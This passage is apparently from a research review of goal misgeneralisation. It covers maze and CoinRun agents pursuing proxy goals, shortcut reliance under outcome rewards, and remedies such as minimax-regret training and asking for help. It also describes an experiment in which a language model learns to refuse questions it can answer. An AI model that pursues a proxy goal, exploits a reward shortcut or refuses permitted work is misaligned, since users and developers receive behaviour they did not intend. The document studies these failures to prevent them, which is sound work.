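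They then searched a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, high values appeared where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the values in them with values from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the replacement changed the most likely move at the choice point in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly by carrying the location of the cheese, although the 11% shows that they carry some other information too.

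Mini and colleagues also set just one of the layer's 32,768 values to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

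Subtracting the difference that the cheese made to the layer's values greatly reduced the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a pattern of activity associated with the top right corner attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese pattern and adding the corner pattern worked together without interfering with each other, which fits the idea that the network handles the two goals partly separately.

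The CoinRun and maze agents fail in similar ways, but possibly for different reasons. Trinh and colleagues found no sign that their CoinRun agent represented the coin, so it would presumably have to learn to recognise coins before it could pursue them. The maze network already represents the cheese and often goes to it, and a small edit can change how much the cheese influences its behaviour.

### Simplicity, colour and chance

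Nobody designed the reward to favour moving right over reaching the coin, so something else must have determined which goal the agent learned. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, conjectures that training tends to produce the simplest goal that succeeds. A simpler goal should take fewer of a network's parameters to specify, leaving more of them free to take any value. With three parameters, fixing one leaves a plane of solutions and fixing two leaves only a line, so a search that starts at a random point is more likely to end up on the plane.

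The post offers this as a guess, without experiments. Its CoinRun example compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", which is obviously more complex. But the intended goal was just to get the coin, which is much less clearly more complex than getting to the end. A commenter on the post suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than simplicity.

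Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined one such choice by training over 1,000 agents to reach yellow, red or white lines. They first found that the game in the original experiment shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When the objects remained visible, they were only one to four pixels in size, so the agent had little shape to recognise.

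This makes the 89% figure weaker evidence that the agent preferred colour. An agent with no preference might go to whichever object it could see and choose at random if it saw both or neither. If the objects disappear independently, it would see only the gem in 40% of mazes, both objects in 40% and neither in 10%, so it would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. The original agent's 89% is still well above that, but the gap is smaller than it would be against an expected 50%.

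Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible and had pure colours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the selection of training mazes. Each agent then played 1,000 test mazes. When the objects were a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went to the gem much more often than the line, as in the original experiment. When they were a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went to the line more often, while others still went to the gem more often. Agents whose training differed only in the seed therefore appeared to have generalised differently, some by colour and others by shape.

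The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. On a black background, a green line does not appear in the red grid, so an agent that uses only that grid goes to the yellow gem. In the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, so an agent that uses this grid can be expected to go to the line. The seed influences which grid an agent relies on, and both work equally well in training.

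To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and tested them with a red line against a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

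Agents trained on a red line against black could find it in only one grid, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected the choice of grid to make no difference. Yet when these agents faced a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each, and the researchers do not know why. They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and some behaviours appeared in only one agent. For example, one agent navigated competently but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who trained only a few agents would probably never see such a case, or might mistake it for the normal result if they did.

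### Predicting goals from training history

Brown and Young looked for patterns across many training histories. Their mazes contained objects in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which gave 12 possible goals. An agent earned +1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and copies of them then trained on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents. The researchers later added agents that had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze, for 298 in all. Every agent then played 100 episodes with each of the 276 pairs of objects. The evidence discussed earlier that the agents' preferences are coherent comes from these choices.

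Brown and Young call a feature salient if it strongly affects an agent's later preferences. Shape was generally more salient than colour, the cross was the most salient shape, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least salient feature. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared much less about diamonds. Salience depends on how the world appears to a particular network. The agent in the original yellow-line maze preferred colour, but the objects there were only a few pixels across. Brown and Young drew each object at 16 by 16 pixels, which made shape much easier to detect.

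Agents also kept preferences they had learned from earlier goals. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had helped it in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of two such goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

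Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict these effects. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

First, the method describes each object by a list φ with one entry for each of four colours and six shapes. These include one colour and two shapes that never appeared as goals. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1, and the others are 0. The object's value to the agent is

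v = φ · Sw,

where w holds the ten changing numbers, called latent variables, and S is a fixed table of numbers called the saliency matrix. In effect, S controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.

Second, the method turns values into behaviour. If a maze contains objects A and B, the probability that the agent reaches A first is

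exp(v_A) / (1 + exp(v_A) + exp(v_B)),

where the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

Third, it simulates training by adjusting w in small steps to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. With a single object in the maze, the probability of reaching it is p = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)), and the quantity to increase is

J = p + τh(p).

The function h(p) is the entropy, which is largest when success and failure are equally likely. It stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect, and τ sets the strength of this effect. Working out the direction of steepest increase gives

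∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

All the changes to w are therefore in the direction Sᵀφ, and they stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If the goal's value at the start of the stage was v₀, the value of any other object φ′ changes by

(1/τ − v₀) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

The first factor is how much the agent still has to learn about its goal. The fraction measures how similar the other object is to the goal. A second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced, so anything the agent learned about the new goal in the first stage leaves it less to learn in the second.

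Fourth, the method compares the predicted choices with the real ones and adjusts S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. Together these contain 57 numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.

An example with Brown and Young's fitted numbers shows how this reproduces their findings. For simplicity, suppose that all values start at zero and each stage runs until the goal's value reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43. The features then end up with these values:

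| Feature | Trained on red cross | Trained on red diamond | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Cross | 0.97 | −0.20 | 0.36 |
| Diamond | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

When an agent trains only on a red cross, about two thirds of the value goes to the cross. An agent that has already trained on a red diamond values red at 0.80, so a red cross starts the second stage with a value of 0.60 and has only 0.83 left to gain. The cross reaches 0.36 instead of 0.97, red becomes more valuable than before, and the diamond keeps nearly all its value because the second stage gives no evidence against it. Brown and Young saw the same pattern in the real agent with this training history, where red strengthened and the agent learned only weakly about the cross.

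Excluding near-ties, the method correctly predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time across all the data. The figure was 79.0% when counting only episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects. A version that considered only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7%, respectively. The researchers calculated these figures on the same data they used to fit the 57 numbers, but holding back a quarter of the training histories barely increased the method's main measure of error, from 0.151 to 0.153. On that measure, uniform guessing scored 0.368, and the best possible score for any method that adds up separate feature values was 0.125.

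A stricter test fitted the method only to agents trained in one stage, then used it to predict the preferences of agents trained in two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing, so the method had some predictive value for a kind of training history it had not been fitted to. The order of the stages mattered less than the individual cases might suggest, since a version that treated both stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.153 on the full data, almost as low as the original's.

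The method assumes that a colour has the same value whatever the object's shape, which suits objects built from separate features but may not suit more complicated goals. Brown and Young tested only one network design and one training algorithm, in mazes, with at most two training stages. Modern language models are far larger, go through many more training stages, and have goals that are not a list of colours and shapes.

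Random variation between training runs also limits prediction. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed and relied on the large number of similar training histories to even out the differences. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed could reverse an agent's preference. A method that uses only an agent's training goals and their order makes the same prediction for every seed, so it can't predict these reversals.

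## When a shortcut is enough to earn the reward

Picking the longer answer earned a perfect score when the longer answer was always correct, and 0.98 when it was correct in 980 of 1,000 questions. Either score would look like success, but more training on the same questions gives the learner no incentive to change after a perfect score and a small incentive after 0.98. Reward sufficiency is exact in the first case and approximate in the second, and the term can describe either a feature or a policy.

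### Sufficient features and sufficient policies

Take one answer from one of the arithmetic questions. Let S record whether it is the longer of the two, C whether it agrees with the calculation, and R the reward for choosing it. The shortcut S is reward-sufficient if someone who already knows S can't predict R any better by also learning C. Chen and colleagues write this condition as

R ⊥ C | S,

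meaning that R is independent of C given S. They assume that it holds on the training distribution and fails outside it, where the shortcut no longer predicts reward and correct reasoning still needs the causal feature.

For a policy π, let J(π) be its expected reward in training and J* the highest expected reward that any policy could earn there. The policy is reward-sufficient within a margin ε if

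J(π) ≥ J* − ε.

If this holds with ε = 0, the policy is exactly sufficient. Picking the longer answer is exactly sufficient when the longer answer is always correct. In the original set of questions, it is sufficient only for margins of 0.02 or more.

The table below applies both definitions to sets of questions that differ only in how often the longer answer is correct. The middle column shows how many bits of information C gives about the reward for a randomly drawn answer when S is already known. One bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss.

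| Longer answer correct | Information that C adds to S | Shortfall from picking the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of questions | 0 bits | 0 |
| 98% | 0.14 bits | 0.02 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0 bits | 1.00 |

The policy is the same in every row, so calling it reward-sufficient makes no sense without naming a distribution. The last row also shows that the two definitions can disagree. When the shorter answer is always correct, length still completely determines the reward, so it is a sufficient feature, but a policy that picks the longer answer earns nothing.

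If S is a sufficient feature and nothing besides S and C affects the reward, some policy that looks only at S is exactly sufficient. The reverse does not hold, because another feature can help predict reward without changing the best choice. For example, suppose the longer answer is always correct, but a faulty checker rejects one correct answer in ten on division questions. Knowing that a question involves division then improves the prediction of reward, but the longer answer is still the best choice.

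The difference between exact and approximate sufficiency matters because training responds only to differences in reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised learner that mixes several fixed policies and learns only how often to use each. Policy i has weight w_i and expected reward r_i, and J is the average reward of the mixture. Each weight depends on an adjustable score, which training changes at the rate

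w_i (r_i − J).

Any policy that earns less than the best one eventually loses all its weight. Policies that tie for the best have the same r_i − J, so the one with more weight gains faster and its lead grows, as long as some worse policy keeps the average reward J below theirs.

Suppose this learner mixes flawless calculation with picking the longer answer. On the original questions, calculation earns 1.00 and picking the longer answer earns 0.98, so the learner eventually settles on calculation. But the speed of the change is proportional to the gap in reward, so a gap of 0.02 makes it fifty times slower than against a policy that earned nothing. If the longer answer is always correct, the gap is zero and the mix never changes. If the learner also guesses at random some of the time, training removes the guessing and increases the lead of whichever other policy started ahead. Real networks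 change their policies as they learn, so this model is only a rough guide.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals, represented by utility functions U and Ũ, if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. For the arithmetic questions, U could assign 1 to choosing the correct answer and Ũ could assign 1 to choosing the longer one. If the longer answer is always correct in training, the environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ.

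Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may output any agent optimal for U on the training distributions. An agent here is a rule that gives a policy for every distribution of situations, including those outside training. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, whose optimal policies all do very badly by U in some situation, the method may output an agent that misgeneralises its goal.

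To prove this, consider an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, it is also optimal for U on every training distribution, so the method may output it. Since Ũ diverges substantially from U, the agent does very badly by U on some distribution. That can't be a training distribution, because the agent is optimal for U on all of those. The agent is still optimal for Ũ on the new distribution, so its failure there is not due to incompetence.

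The lemma proves that misgeneralisation is possible, but not that it is likely. The premise already allows the method to output any agent with a perfect record, so the proof only has to show that one such agent misgeneralises. Friedl and colleagues define a training method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. This definition assigns no probabilities, so a method that nearly always produced an agent with the intended goal would still satisfy the premise if its developers had no reason to expect this.

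The lemma matters in practice because, under its conditions, no test on the training distributions can show developers which agent they have, as with the perfect score in arithmetic. They need either a training method that favours the intended goal over others that earn equal reward, or new situations in which pursuing those goals earns different rewards.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model in which the tie has visible consequences. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to imitate two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Every question carried a label, A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels, and after this stage the model responded as each character about half the time.

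They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer them, but training did not penalise refusing questions labelled B, and Alice, the character that earned reward, refused them. The same pattern appeared in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. But the researchers had planted both characters and had given the model no character that answered under both labels, so the experiment, like the lemma, shows only that such failures can happen.

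Exact ambiguity is also easily lost. In the original arithmetic set, the 20 questions with a shorter correct answer remove it, because a policy that picks the longer answer is no longer optimal for U. The lemma then does not apply, and even one such question in a million would be enough to rule it out. But the shortcut still earned 0.98, and real training rarely finds the very best policy.

### When distinguishing cases are rare

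Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyse this approximate case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They divide an environment into levels. Each level is a fully specified situation, such as one maze with its walls, mouse and cheese in particular places. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training on such levels never penalises a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly.

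A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. The return is the total reward from one attempt at a level, with later rewards counting for less. Several policies may be optimal for the proxy, and the definition requires only one of them to fall short. For example, if the proxy is to reach the corner of a maze, one mouse may stay there while another goes on to fetch the cheese. Both are optimal for the proxy, but the mouse that stays in the corner earns nothing under the true goal. If walls cut off the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because no policy can earn anything under the true goal.

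Suppose that a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and that all other levels are non-distinguishing. Suppose also that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of the best expected return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if α ≤ ε, one of the policies within that margin is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there.

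The proof constructs the policy. In every level it does something optimal for the proxy, and in the distinguishing levels it picks the behaviour that falls more than C short. Let V be its expected return under the true goal and V* that of a policy that is optimal for the true goal in every level. In training,

V(train) = α V(distinguishing) + (1 − α) V(non-distinguishing).

The two policies earn the same in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels the constructed policy earns at least 0 and the optimal one at most 1, so

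V(train) ≥ V*(train) − α.

The training shortfall is therefore at most α, which is within the margin ε. In deployment, the policy loses more than C in a share β of the levels and nothing in the rest, so its shortfall is more than βC.

Suppose that α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5. The policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the margin ε, but its deployment shortfall exceeds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The arithmetic example fits the same pattern, with α = 0.02, β = 0.5 and a full point lost on each awkward question.

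The margin ε stands for how far training stops short of the optimum. The designers don't choose it as a tolerance, and they usually can't measure it because they don't know the best possible return. Longer training should reduce it.

Theorem 1, like Lemma 1, shows only what is possible, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model which of the near-optimal policies training would find. The danger may remain even when α exceeds ε. A policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing level has a training shortfall of more than αC, so the margin is certain to exclude it only when αC ≥ ε. If C = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, α must be at least 4%. A policy that fails in only some of the distinguishing levels is even harder to exclude.

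### Training on the levels where the policy falls shortest

Rare levels have little influence because ordinary training averages over all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the objective. The regret of a policy in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

the best return that any policy π′ could earn there minus what π earns. The minimax expected regret objective is to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

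min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ),

where Λ is a distribution over levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret on it. This amounts to a game between the learner and an adversary, a second program that chooses the training levels. If the learner ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary earns the most by choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, however rare those mazes were in the original distribution. In the arithmetic example, it would choose only the 20 awkward questions, and the regret of picking the longer answer would jump from 0.02 to 1.

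Theorem 2 in the same paper shows that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best return on the deployment distribution. The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. One policy could then act optimally in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every distribution the adversary could choose, including the deployment distribution. With ε = 0.02, the policy's deployment return is at most 0.02 below the best possible, whereas ordinary training with the same margin allowed a gap of more than 0.45.

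The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. If the levels it finds always have regret within 0.05 of the worst, the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.07. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible distribution is within ε of the optimum for minimax regret.

Hidden information is a more serious problem. Suppose that in some levels the reward lies behind one of two doors and the agent can't tell which. The best it can do is choose at random, so its worst-case regret can't fall below 0.5. It can then lose up to 0.5 in other levels, where it could see everything it needed, without raising its worst-case regret. The objective gives it no incentive to stop pursuing a proxy goal in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined version of the objective could deal with this.

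Training on the levels with the lowest return does not work. An adversary that minimises return can choose unsolvable levels, where the learner gets no reward and learns nothing. Regret is zero in those levels, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a return-minimising adversary on mazes with cheese, in most runs about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary levels.

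### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three kinds of maze on a 13 by 13 grid, adapted from the maze games of Langosco and colleagues. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and can be anywhere in distinguishing ones. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish share a square in non-distinguishing levels and are usually apart in distinguishing ones. In Keys and Chests, most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are approximately non-distinguishing, and most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are distinguishing.

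The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with runs at 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested every policy on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, with levels drawn from a fixed distribution, produced goal misgeneralisation in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until the share reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent it. Below these thresholds, the mice were still competent. They did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in distinguishing ones they reached the corner or the dish or collected surplus keys.

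A designer could not rely on these thresholds, or on the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, elsewhere. The dish was deliberately conspicuous, since the network received its position six times and the cheese's only once. When the network received each position once, every training method was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Further copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to fail. Training time also mattered somewhat. With 0.1% distinguishing levels in Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower shares, ordinary training did worse even after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

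The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train the policy on them. One method, PLR⊥, can only store levels it has drawn from the original training distribution. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones, but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

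In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly with 1% distinguishing levels, where ordinary training failed, and some did so with fewer. The most successful combination was ACCEL using the exact best possible return for each maze, which a separate program calculated. It was robust in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. With none, it failed like the others. Another version of ACCEL, whose edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, generalised correctly even without distinguishing levels.

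Exact regret is rarely available because calculating it requires the optimal policy, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tested an estimate, which subtracts the learner's current average return in a level from the highest return it had ever achieved there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. High returns rarely happen by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate of the best possible return was too low.

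Suppose the best possible return in a level is 0.9, the learner's best return so far is 0.4 and its current average is 0.35. The true regret is 0.55, but the estimated regret is only 0.05. In a more familiar level, where the learner's best return is 0.9 and its average is 0.7, the estimate is 0.2, so the adversary chooses that level instead. The learner then gets little practice in the levels where it is failing, and its best return there stays low. ACCEL's freedom to edit levels seems to have made this problem worse by giving it more ways to follow a misleading estimate.

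Researchers are still working on better estimates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also states that the theory depends on the two players reaching an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. Under suitable rewards, the learner can then solve every solvable level, but actual training may stop well before equilibrium.

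*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses another approach, which favours levels that the learner solves sometimes but not reliably, instead of using regret. This may work better for teaching skills than for correcting goals. A mouse that always runs to the corner and stays there never solves a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so this approach would pass over the mazes that could correct its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested such methods against goal misgeneralisation.

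### When nobody can supply the distinguishing cases

The regret-based remedy requires that training can include levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Nobody needs to know the proxy goal or recognise such a level.

The mazes met the first requirement because someone had written a program that could put the cheese anywhere. An adversary can expose a shortcut only in situations its designers make available. If a program that writes arithmetic questions always makes the correct answer longer, no method of choosing among its questions will reveal a model's reliance on length. Designers no longer have to guess the shortcut, but they still need a source of situations varied enough to make it fail. That seems realistic for simulated robots and much harder for a language model that has to handle any request from its users.

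Adding new situations to training as they arise may not correct the underlying policy. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model whose questions were labelled by year. Training on 2025 questions improved its performance on those, but it still underperformed on questions from 2026 and 2027. A further round of training on 2026 questions improved its performance on that year but not on 2027.

The second requirement is a problem because rewards are most likely to be wrong in unusual situations. Suppose the answer key for one arithmetic question mistakenly gives 17 × 24 as 398. A flawless calculator earns 0 on it when 1 was possible, so its measured regret is the maximum possible. An adversary would present this question repeatedly until the learner answered 398. In ordinary training, the error would come up once in a thousand questions and have little effect.

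If training can't include cases that distinguish the shortcut from the intended goal, an agent might still ask for help, as the CoinRun agent could in experiments by Trinh and colleagues. They tested five ways to decide when it should ask, each measuring uncertainty from the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions. With every measure, the agent collected more coins than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely, and the measures did not differ significantly.

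Because these requests mostly came too late, Trinh and colleagues also tried a program that detects unusual inputs, using either the screen image or the agent's internal representation of it. The second version did better than the first, but only about as well as requesting help at random moments. Its requests had no apparent connection with the coin, which the detector could hardly respond to if the agent's representation contained no trace of it. Random requests probably helped because they brought in the expert before the agent had gone past the coin.

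Asking for help also requires an expert who knows what to do in the new situation. Here the expert had trained on exactly the levels that the first agent lacked. In practice the expert might be a person, and Trinh and colleagues' reward did not include a penalty for taking up that person's time. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) have since built a set of test environments for this problem. The agent must decide when to hand over control, although it never interacted with experts in training.

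In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that can ask a mentor for help while it learns, in a setting where some mistakes are irreparable. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking at a rate that does not fall towards zero or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a standard online learner could learn, the agent can avoid catastrophe even as the rate at which it asks falls towards zero.

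## The argument that outcome rewards screen off causal features

The results on ambiguous training environments prove only that a learner may end up relying on a shortcut. Chen and colleagues go further, arguing that training on outcome rewards tends to settle on a shortcut whenever the shortcut is enough to earn the reward, and that the causal feature then disappears from the model's internal representation. They call this "reward-induced manifold collapse". They state their assumptions explicitly, so readers can check how much each one contributes to the conclusion.

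### The argument step by step

Theorem 1 in their paper has three premises:

1. In training, the reward R is independent of the causal feature C given the shortcut S, or R ⊥ C | S.
2. S is far easier to learn than C. The measure of difficulty is the smallest number of examples from which a randomly initialised network could learn the feature to a given accuracy.
3. Among solutions that earn about the same reward, training favours the one that is easier to learn.

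The conclusion concerns the representation Z, meaning the numbers that the network computes from a question on the way to its answer. According to the theorem, Z ends up close to a function of the shortcut alone, and

I(Z; C | S) = 0.

The mutual information I(Z; C) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about C. The conditional version, I(Z; C | S), is the reduction for someone who already knows S. In the arithmetic questions, again taken one answer at a time, S is length and C is the calculation. If the longer answer is correct in 98% of questions, a network that uses only length still has 0.86 bits of information about C. But it has no information about C beyond what S provides, because length is all it uses.

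This is true of every function of S, even one that gives the same output for every question. Once S is known, the function's output is known too, so it adds no information. The zero in the theorem therefore describes a network that relies on the shortcut, but it is no reason to expect training to produce one.

I(Z; C | S) can also be 0 for a network that does the calculation. Suppose the longer answer is always correct in training, and the network works out the product, compares it with the answer and keeps only the verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". That verdict matches S on every training answer, so I(Z; C | S) is 0. The two networks differ in how they reach the verdict, which this quantity does not measure.

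### Compression does not favour the shortcut

Chen and colleagues support their third premise with the information bottleneck, a principle for summarising data. A good summary keeps whatever helps to predict a target and discards the rest. Here the input is the question X, the summary is Z and the target is the reward, so the quantity to minimise is

−I(Z; R) + β I(X; Z).

The first term favours representations that predict the reward. The second penalises representations for keeping information about the question, and β sets the size of the penalty.

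The bottleneck penalises only the information a network keeps, not the work of computing it. A one-bit verdict therefore adds β to the loss whether it comes from comparing two lengths or from multiplying two numbers, even though multiplying takes more work. When the longer answer is always correct, both verdicts predict the reward perfectly and both networks have a loss of −1 + β. When the longer answer is correct in 98% of questions, the verdict from length has a loss of −0.86 + β and the one from arithmetic still has a loss of −1 + β, so arithmetic has the lower loss. Storing the product as well would add to the loss, but a network can calculate the product and then discard it.

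*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) makes a related criticism of the bottleneck. If a hidden factor influences both the input and the target, the best summary keeps traces of that factor because they help predict the target, even though the traces have no causal effect on it. The bottleneck therefore rewards predictive features, whether or not they are causal.

The independence premise does not favour the shortcut either. If the reward is accurate, C determines whether an answer earns it, so S adds no information about the reward once C is known, and R ⊥ S | C. In the 98% set, this independence holds exactly, but R ⊥ C | S does not, because C still gives 0.14 bits of information about R once S is known. Both can hold exactly only if the shortcut never fails in training, because if C determines the reward but adds no information about it once S is known, S must determine the reward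 too.

Chen and colleagues do not discuss these points, which follow from their definitions. Together, these points mean that the argument for selection depends entirely on the premises about ease of learning. Chen and colleagues partly concede this when they call the bottleneck a conceptual surrogate for the real training loss and acknowledge, in their limitations section, that the effect may weaken where the shortcut is hard to learn or the causal feature is simple.

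### How one feature can stop another from being learned

Even if length is easier to learn than multiplication, a network could learn length first and multiplication later. The argument must therefore explain why learning would stop after the first feature, and the best candidate is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In its example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs learned to use how light the picture was, and did not learn whiskers or the animals' shapes even though they were still in the data.

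An example has little influence on training once the network confidently gets it right. Suppose a network adds its evidence from length and arithmetic into a single margin m, and chooses the correct answer with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, each example's gradient with respect to m has magnitude 1 − p. At the start, m = 0 and the magnitude is 0.5. Once length alone has raised m to 5, it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. Arithmetic would still help, but training now does very little to teach it.

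In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) showed the effect with points on a plane. When a straight line could not separate two classes of points, a small network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When they moved the points slightly, so that a line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting changed this.

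They also proved a version of the effect for a simplified network with two slightly coupled features. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of the features, with s₁² > s₂², and let z₂* be the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

dz₂*/ds₁² < 0,

so making the stronger feature even stronger reduces what the network learns about the weaker one. The theorem does not mention causes. If the causal feature is the stronger one, it starves the shortcut.

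This work concerns supervised learning, but the same calculation applies to outcome rewards. If a correct answer earns 1, the expected reward on a question is p, and its slope with respect to m is p(1 − p). This slope falls from 0.25 to 0.0066 as m rises from 0 to 5, so starvation happens here too. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by scoring each answer against the average of its group, so a question contributed nothing once all 16 sampled answers were correct.

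Outcome rewards may also make it harder to escape a shortcut that sometimes fails. On the 20 awkward questions, relying on length gives a margin of −5, so the probability p of the right answer is 0.0067. The slope of the cross-entropy loss there has a size of 0.993, because the training data supply the right answer. The slope of the expected reward is only 0.0066, because the learner has to sample the right answer to earn any reward. With 16 samples, there is about a 90% chance that all are wrong and the question again contributes nothing.

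### How much data it takes to leave a shortcut

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments suggesting that networks relied more on simple linear features than on complicated ones that predicted the labels better. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports a similar bias towards simple features in transformers, the networks behind most language models. It proposes finding the examples that a small model is slow to learn and including more of them in training. Which features are easy to learn also depends on the network and how the features are presented, as it did for the agents in Brown and Young's mazes.

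Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when the preference gives way. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the rule and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For N examples, the cost of a rule is

L + N × D,

where L is the length of the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per example. They estimate L from how many examples a network needs in order to learn the rule, so a short rule is one that is quick to learn.

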